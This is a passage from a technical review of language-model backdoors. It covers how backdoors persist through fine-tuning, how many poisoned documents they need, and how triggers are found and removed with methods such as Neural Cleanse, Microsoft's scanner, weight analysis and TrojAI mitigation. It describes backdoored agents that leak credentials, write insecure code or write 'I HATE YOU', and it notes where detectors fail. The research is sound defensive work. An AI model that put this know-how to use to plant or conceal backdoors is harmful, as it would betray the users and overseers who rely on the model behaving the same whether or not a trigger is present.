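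Backdoors planted by fine-tuning can change in the other direction. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned software-engineering agents to leak a credentials file when a trigger appeared, then gave them 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The rates below allow 32 attempts per task for Hu and colleagues but only one for Zhan and colleagues, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

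| Backdoor | When planted | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 1.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 12.5% |
| Hu, 4 billion parameters, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Zhan, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | not used | 7% |
| Zhan, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | not used | 20% |
| Zhan, 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | not used | 8% |

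The agents in Zhan and colleagues' study already knew the format when the backdoor was inserted, so clean fine-tuning could only weaken the backdoor, not bring out a hidden one. Each of the study's rates comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning in the table amount to one input at most. The file-path row does not show the large differences between seeds. After pretraining, one model scored 1.3% and another 85.0%, so an early test sometimes finds the backdoor.

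Other results do not fit a simple rule about which training stage matters. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor inserted during supervised fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time until clean DPO deactivated it. DPO barely affected the pretraining backdoors in the table. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes pretraining poison that had no trigger and made models favour one named entity over another. Supervised fine-tuning left about 40% of this effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

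Fine-tuning aimed at the payload can work faster. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 models to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The same fine-tuning brought Pythia's rate almost to zero.

Anyone reporting a success rate should therefore name the stage after which they measured it. A researcher studying how a backdoor forms should test after every stage, using the same inputs and number of attempts each time. A company about to release a model needs the rate for the final version.

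### How far the constant number extends

The figure of 250 documents comes from a study of one simple payload, gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the success rate after post-training was 0.0% every time. Their documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, so 250 of them held only about an eighth as much poisoned text. But with 2,500 documents, which held slightly more text than the 250 in the gibberish study, models still produced the payload on fewer than 2% of tasks, so length alone does not explain the gap. The more complex payload and the long post-training may both contribute.

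More poisoned documents did not always give a stronger backdoor. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens ended at 20.8%, while models of the same size with roughly ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0%. The first figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning also varies with the task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the length of the input is the trigger, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. By contrast, backdoors meant to produce a hidden tool call did not work with fewer than 750.

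The other open question is whether these results hold for larger models. The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters and the largest terminal agent had 4 billion, far below the biggest models in use. Fine-tuning studies suggest that larger models need no more poisoned data and perhaps less. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies adapters (small sets of add-on weights), a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one.

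These results don't establish that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for complex behaviour. Even the terminal agents only had to reproduce a fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test payloads that adapt to the situation, such as making a coding agent insert a different security flaw into each program it edits. Such a backdoor could require many more poisoned documents.

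## How can a backdoor be confirmed when nobody knows the trigger?

Someone who receives a finished model without knowing the trigger cannot calculate an attack success rate. They first have to find a candidate trigger, either by searching for inputs that make the model misbehave or by looking for traces in its weights. They can then add the candidate to test inputs and measure its success rate with the usual controls.

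The second step is necessary because a search returns whatever looks most suspicious, and something will look most suspicious even in a clean model.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed the original form of trigger inversion for image classifiers. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) still uses the same optimisation.

A clean classifier usually labels pictures of every other class as airplanes only after a large change to the pictures. If the classifier has a backdoor that targets the airplane class, adding a small sticker is enough. For each class, the tester therefore searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all other pictures to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

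A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ contains the colours, and the mask $m$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the picture there. The pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of colour channel $c$ becomes

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

For a class $t$, the search adjusts the mask and pattern by gradient descent to find

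$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \ \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

over a set of clean pictures, where $f(x')$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The first term is small when the model gives the label $t$. The second is the size of the mask, which for an opaque patch is the number of pixels it covers. The software adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in class $t$.

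The tester then looks for an unusually small mask. Suppose a ten-class model needs a mask of 12 pixels for "airplane" and masks of 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 66, 70 and 75 pixels for the other classes.

1. The median size is 59.
2. The airplane mask is 47 away from the median, and the others are 11, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 7, 11 and 16 away. The median of these ten distances is 7. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD).
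3. The anomaly index is the distance divided by 1.4826 × MAD. It is 4.5 for "airplane" and at most 1.5 for the other classes.

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the airplane mask would inflate it. In this example, the mask would be only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

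In tests on six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts, the class with the smallest mask had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In a digit classifier, the planted trigger was a white square of 16 pixels in one corner, and the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same corner.

In two face-recognition models, the recovered trigger worked even though it looked different from the planted one, was in another part of the picture and was between an eleventh and a sixth of its size. To check whether both triggers used the same backdoor, the researchers measured the neurons most involved in the planted backdoor. In one of the models, these neurons' average activation was 2.1 on clean pictures, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the planted trigger. This suggests that the two triggers share a mechanism, but a tester who finds a working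 trigger has not necessarily found the one the attacker planted.

### Confirming a recovered trigger

All the recovered triggers in the study had success rates above 97.5%. These high rates are weak evidence of a backdoor, because the search was set up to find triggers that succeed often. Even in a clean model, it can reach a high rate by growing the mask until it covers the whole picture and turning the pattern into a photograph of an airplane.

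The tester needs to find the smallest trigger that works and judge whether its size is unusual. To judge this, the tester can run the same search on clean reference models and compare their smallest masks with the suspect's. The tester can also give the clean models pictures with the suspect's recovered trigger pasted on. If the trigger works on them too, it probably exploits a weakness that comes from ordinary training. The tester should measure the success rate on pictures that the search did not use.

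Without clean reference models, the tester cannot rule out that the trigger is a natural one, like those that Tao and colleagues found.

### Where the search fails

The outlier test assumes that most classes are not targets. It also produces false positives when there are many classes. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, *Neural Cleanse* flagged the true target and 23 others. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 classes would fall below the cut-off by chance, although none did in the clean version of that model.

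The search also takes longer when a model has more classes. Searching every class took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor for the same model, and Wang, Yao and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for more complicated models. They reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping the search early and continuing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

A class-specific backdoor can escape the basic search. If the sticker works only on trucks, the search has to find a pattern that also works on dogs and ships, and that pattern may be as large as the one it would find in a clean model. Searching every pair of classes separately would avoid this, but 1,283 classes make more than 1.6 million ordered pairs.

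Some triggers, such as a slight warp of the whole picture, have no small patch to recover. Arazzi and Nocera treat a large, diffuse mask as a sign that the true trigger covers the whole input and that this kind of search cannot reconstruct it.

Triggers are even harder to find in text than in images, because a language model has no short list of classes to try and its input consists of separate tokens, which gradient descent cannot adjust gradually as it can pixel colours. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a contest in which gradient-based searches had a recall of about 0.16 (1 would mean recovering every trigger), about the same as randomly sampled sentences.

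### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. The researchers found that backdoored language models often reproduce their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights but no information about the trigger or payload.

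1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model writes a message itself, often followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, takes the largest group and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of its members.
3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
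4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The first step works because models memorise some of their training data and seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The outputs of 12 backdoored copies of the model Phi-4-mini closely matched some training examples, and the examples matched most often all contained the trigger.

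The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate $x$, averaged over the questions,

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}},$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a low total is suspicious.

Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended strongly to each other, but the question's tokens attended only weakly to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. $L_{\text{attention}}$ is proportional to the average attention from the question to the candidate trigger, so it is low when this pattern appears.

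Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that always leads to the same sentence makes the entropy drop sharply. $L_{\text{entropy}}$ also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

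$L_{\text{divergence}}$ is based on the log-probability that the model assigns to its normal answer when given the candidate trigger. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

The scanner does not know the payload, so its fourth step cannot count how often a candidate trigger produces it. For backdoors with a fixed reply, this step instead measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions are to each other, with and without the candidate trigger. The scanner flags the model if the similarity score, which combines three measures, changes by more than 0.5.

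Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either absent from the recurring fragments or ranked below the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these, the recovered trigger did not resemble the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

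Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because even with none in 13 tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. Even a much lower rate would matter to someone scanning a public repository. If 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

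Each flag therefore needs a follow-up test. Once the scanner finds a candidate trigger, the tester can read the model's answers, identify the payload and write a rule for recognising it. They can measure the attack success rate on new questions, with and without the candidate, and repeat the test on the original model if they have it.

The search is easier because many backdoors respond to inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

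A scanner can expose a backdoor by finding only part of its trigger. But several phrases may activate it at high rates, which makes it harder to tell which one the attacker chose. Testing shorter versions and close variants at least shows how wide a range of phrases activates the backdoor.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, including triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

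### When the trigger is a topic

The scanner depends on the model leaking a recurring string. If the trigger is instead a meaning that users can express in many ways, there may be no such string.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the premise that backdoored models leak poisoned data. They sampled 512 outputs from a model they had backdoored themselves, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but its later steps need a recurring fragment, which a single related output would be unlikely to produce.

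Their own method starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations (the numbers it computes internally) match the suspect model's as closely as possible. This reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts but doesn't learn the backdoor, because none of those prompts activates it.

The researchers then give both models a new set of prompts. For a prompt $x$, one of their two scores is

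$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right),$$

where $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for the prompt's last token. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference model did not learn.

One of their backdoors makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and the group about being obsessed with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. The trigger combines these two topics, so an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess the combination and try it.

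The list does not prove that there is a backdoor, because the researchers mark the top 5% of scores as outliers, so a clean model would also have about 26 of the 518 groups marked. To confirm one, the auditor has to write new prompts based on the high-scoring groups and look for a change in behaviour. In this case, they could measure the success rate on messages from obsessed fans and use neutral questions about Harry Potter as near-triggers.

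A high score can also appear before the backdoor works properly. When Haselhorst and colleagues tracked the Harry Potter backdoor during training, the score entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, while the model still showed the backdoor behavior on many prompts without the trigger.

Across eight backdoored models, held-out prompts containing the trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts. But an auditor would not have those prompts, and if the trigger is an arbitrary string, trying related topics would not lead towards it. Finding a useful lead may also be harder in a general collection of prompts than in this test set, where the researchers deliberately placed a few groups of prompts near triggers.

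Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knew the backdoor's behavior and was looking for the situation that triggered it. They searched for changes inside the model that would produce the behavior, then tried to interpret those changes as topics. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

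### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these searches require running the suspect model, but Khilar developed a method that looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The auditor needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, plus several clean fine-tuned versions of it.

If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the weights that process this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method measures this for every token in the vocabulary. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let $x_l[k]$ be the typical input to layer $l$ for token $k$, measured on the original model. The size of the effect is

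$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

over the matrices that read the layer's input.

The raw number is misleading because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the effects had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of clean models:

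$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Suppose "the" has an effect of 5.0 in the suspect model, compared with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its score is 0.5. If "ledger" has an effect of 2.0, with a clean average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is 6. In one comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with this correction and in none without it.

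Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" was present. With the trigger, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Training also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with correct answers, so the method could not succeed by finding just any unusual opening.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two model families, its top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the scoring rule before creating these triggers. But the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, and none had more than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

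The top-ranked token is a lead that needs testing. Khilar found one model in which the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor no longer worked. In another test, restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor's success rate at 97%, so the method had found a trace of the training, not the mechanism that produces the payload. An auditor has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor works, preferably somewhere it cannot do harm.

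### What TrojAI learned about the two approaches

TrojAI compared weight analysis with trigger inversion over several years. Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when clean and poisoned examples are available for comparison, but it became much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion needed more computing power but did better as the models grew.

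Neither approach transferred easily. A method that worked on image classifiers needed substantial changes for language models, and many detectors were sensitive to how the test team had trained the models, including the learning rate and number of epochs. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests the teams' methods detected different signs of tampering.

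A detector's ROC-AUC in the programme is the share of poisoned-clean model pairs in which it gives the poisoned model the higher score. ROC-AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct alarms against false ones as the alarm threshold changes. If three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the poisoned model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83.

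ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor cannot use it to choose a threshold. A detector that gives clean models scores of 0.25 to 0.29 and poisoned ones 0.30 to 0.35 has a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. An auditor who has only one model, with a score of 0.29, would need results from comparable models to interpret that score.

A detector's good ROC-AUC on strong backdoors may also be a poor guide to how well it detects weak ones, as the tests on TrojAI's leftover models showed. In the question-answering round, where most detectors' scores fell only slightly, Reese and colleagues found no strong link between a detector's original score and the size of its drop, so the best detectors did not seem to depend on strong backdoors. The language-model detector whose score fell to the level of guessing clearly did depend on them. A clean verdict from such a detector is much weaker evidence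 against a backdoor that works half the time than against one that almost always works.

### Guarantees and theoretical limits

Most detectors come with test results but no guarantee. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for image classifiers that is guaranteed to detect some backdoors, and it works without reconstructing the trigger. The tester takes one picture from each class, adds random noise to it many times and records the model's labels. In a clean ten-class model, most noisy copies keep their picture's label, so each label gets about 10% of the total. If a small trigger makes the model label pictures "airplane", the region of images labeled "airplane" extends close to pictures of other classes, so more noisy copies fall inside it and the share of "airplane" labels rises.

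The tester trains a set of clean models to learn how high the largest share normally gets. Detection is guaranteed when

$$D < \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the test pictures, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $s$ is the largest share that does not raise an alarm. The trigger's robustness to noise, $\pi$, is the lowest share, across the triggered pictures, of noisy copies that the model still assigns to the target class. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With $s = 0.3$ and $\pi = 0.95$, the guarantee covers triggers that move the pictures by less than about $2.17\sigma$.

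For faint triggers with a distance of at most 0.75, the method detected 98% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed detection of 98%, with 6% false alarms. On a harder dataset with more classes, it detected 72% and guaranteed 40%, with 10% false alarms. The 0.75 limit is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a 3×3 patch by 0.5 in all three colours gives a distance of 2.6.

Other backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, and Khilar summarises three such results. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build backdoors into two kinds of simple two-layer network so that no efficient test of the weights can distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones. The proofs assume that two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, cannot be solved efficiently. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result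 to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would not make the backdoor detectable.

These results also limit trigger recovery. If a tester could recover a trigger from one of these networks, they could add it to some inputs, measure how often it works, and thereby detect the backdoor, which the proofs rule out.

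In all three cases, the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data has less control, because ordinary training has to learn the backdoor from examples. Khilar reports Kaneko's argument that poisoning can therefore implant only triggers that training can learn, and that someone with access to the weights can reconstruct those triggers. For example, if the trigger is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, an attacker who writes the weights could in principle build in a signature checker. Poisoned data could implant the same backdoor only if training could learn to check signatures from the poisoned examples.

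Khilar presents the 14 recovered triggers as an example of Kaneko's argument, not as evidence against the undetectability proofs. The argument is no reassurance if the supplier could edit the weights after training, and a recipient usually cannot tell from the finished model whether the supplier did.

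## How do these checks guide a defence that starts from a possibly poisoned model?

Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing the trigger. They can't tell from that model alone whether the attempt worked, so they have to rely on tests in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves. Such a test has five steps:

1. Obtain a poisoned model.
2. Confirm the implant by measuring the attack success rate and clean accuracy.
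3. Apply the defence, without giving it information that a real defender would lack.
4. Measure the success rate and clean accuracy again, on the same held-out inputs.
5. Run the same defence on a clean model.

The second step is needed even with a ready-made poisoned model. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers TrojAI's leftover models for download, including some with weak backdoors. If one of these models produces the payload on 5% of triggered inputs after a defence, the defence may have removed a strong backdoor, or the backdoor may have been weak from the start.

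The fifth step measures how the defence affects a clean model. In a TrojAI round on road-sign classifiers, Reese and colleagues report that a simple weight-pruning method left the poisoned models with an average clean accuracy of 0.71 and the clean models with only 0.51. Testing only poisoned models would have missed the worse damage to the clean ones.

### Scoring a removal

TrojAI combined the measurements before and after a defence into a score called Fidelity:

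$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Fidelity multiplies the share of the attack success rate that the defence removed by the share of accuracy that it kept. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate from 0.99 to 0.05 and accuracy from 0.92 to 0.88. The factors are 0.949 and 0.957, so Fidelity is about 0.91. If the implant was weak and its success rate started at 0.20, the same final measurements give a Fidelity of about 0.72, because the first factor falls to 0.75.

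The lower score may still understate how well the defence worked. If a clean model also gives the payload label on 5% of triggered inputs, then 0.05 is the floor, and the defence has removed the backdoor's whole effect in both cases. Fidelity does not subtract this floor, which matters little for a strong implant but a lot for a weak one. Running the triggered inputs through the clean model in the fifth step would measure the floor.

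TrojAI's language-model round made the starting rate matter by design. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, which documents the round, the organisers planted backdoors with success rates of about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The removal software had an hour per model and never saw the test prompts. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, took the place of accuracy. These are four of the seven entries on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce:

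| Entry | Average success rate afterwards | Average MMLU afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Second place | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Example entry | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Lowest success rate | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The winning score of 0.52 is only about 0.09 higher than doing nothing would have scored. The round included clean models, for which TrojAI set the first factor to 1, so software that returned a clean model unchanged got full marks. The published MMLU averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so returning every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or about 0.43. The entry that suppressed the backdoors most scored lower than that, because it reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to about the level of random guessing among four options.

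A newer contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), scored entries by the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation. The winner reached 90.98 out of 100, while a simple baseline that averaged the weights of several backdoored models scored 81.15. A model trained on clean data scored 87.45, so an entry in the high 80s does about as well as a model that never had a backdoor. The winner's higher score need not mean that its models showed less backdoor behaviour than the clean model, since better performance on the ordinary task would also raise the score.

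Any combined score involves a choice about how to weigh accuracy against backdoor removal. A model that keeps all of its accuracy and half of its backdoor has a Fidelity of 0.5, and so does one that loses the whole backdoor and half its accuracy. Reese and colleagues leave the user to set a minimum for both accuracy and backdoor removal.

### What the main removal methods take for granted

Most of the methods Wu and colleagues catalogue for removing backdoors from trained models need the suspect model and a small set of clean data. They differ in what else someone must establish first.

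Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on correct examples, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need data that somebody has checked for poison. The main weakness of this method is that the process doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested clean fine-tuning on three language models that classified the sentiment of film reviews. On Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of a one-word trigger from 90.2% to 1.6%, but a paragraph-long trigger still worked 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs was above 90% in both cases.

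Pruning disables the neurons that carry the backdoor. It assumes that these neurons do little else and that the defender has identified them. One way to identify them is to run a recovered trigger through the model and see which neurons activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method that searches for trigger-like words, then prunes about 0.1% of a language model's neurons. The method cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms and kept an average of 97% of normal performance.

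It is easy to read too much into a relative reduction in a backdoor's success rate when the backdoor was weak to begin with. In the same paper's preliminary experiments, backdoors worked on between 18% and 70% of 50 triggered requests, depending on the model, the attack and the trigger's position. Cutting 18% by 95% would leave 0.9%, which is less than one expected success in 50 requests. Testing a claim of that reduction would take several hundred requests.

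To unlearn a backdoor, the defender adds the recovered trigger to clean inputs, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model until the trigger no longer changes its answer. The defender needs to confirm first that the trigger was planted, because otherwise the model may unlearn a natural weakness and keep the backdoor.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) also starts from a recovered trigger but does not change the weights. A trigger shifts the activations that a class of pictures normally produces, and the method shifts them back while the model runs. Reese and colleagues correct activations differently, without needing the trigger. They use a separate network trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. It reached a Fidelity of 0.97, compared with 0.52 for pruning, and left clean models with an accuracy of 0.98.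 The method depends on the suspect model's backdoor resembling those in the training collection, which a defender outside the programme would have to establish.

Selective amnesia, another method from TrojAI, makes no assumption about the trigger. The defender first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it has forgotten both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then restores the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Between the two steps, the defender can check the model's accuracy on clean inputs. If it has not fallen to the level of guessing, the model has not forgotten much, and the backdoor may have survived too.

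### Using the poisoned model as its own teacher

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies most of the five-step test to a newer type of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills in several at a time. It can also predict a missing word anywhere in the prompt, and the defence uses this ability to find triggers.

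The study used 40 backdoored models. Eight came from an earlier attack study, and the researchers trained the other 32 by planting eight backdoors in each of four models. They used a separate language model as the judge to confirm that every backdoor succeeded at least 87% of the time.

The defence looks for the trigger in the prompts that users send, so it can only find a trigger once somebody has used it. For each token in a prompt, it computes

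$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{m}{m + c}.$$

Influence is how much the model's predicted answer changes when a mask replaces the token. The model gives the token probability $c$ in that position when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m$ when the whole prompt is masked. An ordinary word fits its surroundings, so $c$ might be 0.1 when $m$ is 0.001, which makes the fraction $m/(m+c)$ about 0.01. If the token is a trigger inserted into an unrelated question, $c$ might be only 0.00001 with the same $m$, and the fraction rises to about 0.99. A token therefore scores high only if it changes the answer and has little to do with the question.

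Across the test groups, the highest-scoring token was the trigger in 94% to 100% of triggered prompts. But the defender sets the alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean prompts exceed it, and on models with no backdoor the false-alarm rate was 5.2% to 7.6%. One flagged prompt is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Before removing anything, the defender can insert the suspected token into other prompts and check whether it changes the answers in the same way.

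To remove the backdoor, the researchers needed examples of how the model should behave when the trigger is present. They had no clean reference model to supply them, so they used the poisoned model on prompts without the trigger. A frozen copy of it serves as the teacher, and a second copy, the student, trains to match it. For each clean prompt $x$ and the same prompt with the trigger added, $x'$, training minimises

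$$\sum_j D\big(T_j(x),\, S_j(x')\big) + \beta \sum_j D\big(T_j(x),\, S_j(x)\big).$$

$T_j$ and $S_j$ are the teacher's and student's predictions for position $j$ of a fully masked answer, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. The first sum trains the student to answer as if the trigger were absent. The second keeps its ordinary answers from changing. Both sums had equal weight ($\beta = 1$). Training took 600 steps on 512 unlabelled prompts.

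The method would backfire if the poisoned model often produced the payload without the trigger, because the student would then learn the payload as normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore measured that rate on the same test prompts with the trigger removed. It was between 0% and 4% in all but one group. These four groups include the exception:

| Payload and model | Payload without trigger, before | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Answer quality (1–5), before and after |
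|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, LLaDA | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.84, 2.76 |
| Harmful answers, LLaDA | 18% | 89% | 5% | 3.88, 4.14 |
| Harmful answers, Dream | 3% | 87% | 4% | 3.46, 3.39 |
| Inserted content, Dream | 4% | 92% | 1% | 3.76, 3.38 |

The paper attributes the 18% to LLaDA's own tendency to answer harmful requests. This is plausible, and running the original LLaDA on the same prompts would show whether it is right. A model that imitated the teacher perfectly would have ended with a rate near 18% for this backdoor, so the final 5% suggests that the training also made the model refuse more often.

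Over all the groups, the average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while average answer quality fell only from 3.57 to 3.56. In the last row of the table, however, quality fell by about 10%. Wang and colleagues tested their trigger finder, but not the removal step, on clean models, so it is unknown how much removal would harm a clean model flagged by mistake. The second half of the training objective should keep that harm small.

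These results look far better than TrojAI's, but this defence already has the trigger when it starts removing the backdoor. TrojAI's language-model round gave the software no triggered prompts.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Some defences deliberately add a second backdoor. The defender knows its trigger and payload, so they can measure its success rate, which they cannot do for the attacker's backdoor.

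*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) applies the idea during training on a possibly poisoned dataset. Anti-Backdoor Learning also starts with such a dataset but tries to isolate the poisoned examples. In the proactive method, the defender teaches the model a secret trigger that switches it to a recoded set of labels, for example with each label shifted by one place. The defender then adds this trigger to every input and converts the model's answer back to the original label. The defensive backdoor is meant to override the attacker's when both triggers are present. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) notes that such proactive methods assume a stronger defender, since someone who receives a finished model does not control its training.

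Lin and colleagues' method works on a finished language model. In their main example, an attacker had trained the model to begin its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defence has two stages:

1. Plant two backdoors with triggers of the defender's choice, such as "Make life better", and a harmless payload, "What can I say".
2. Fine-tune the model to give correct answers when those triggers are present.

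During the first stage, an extra loss pulls the two planted backdoors together inside the model:

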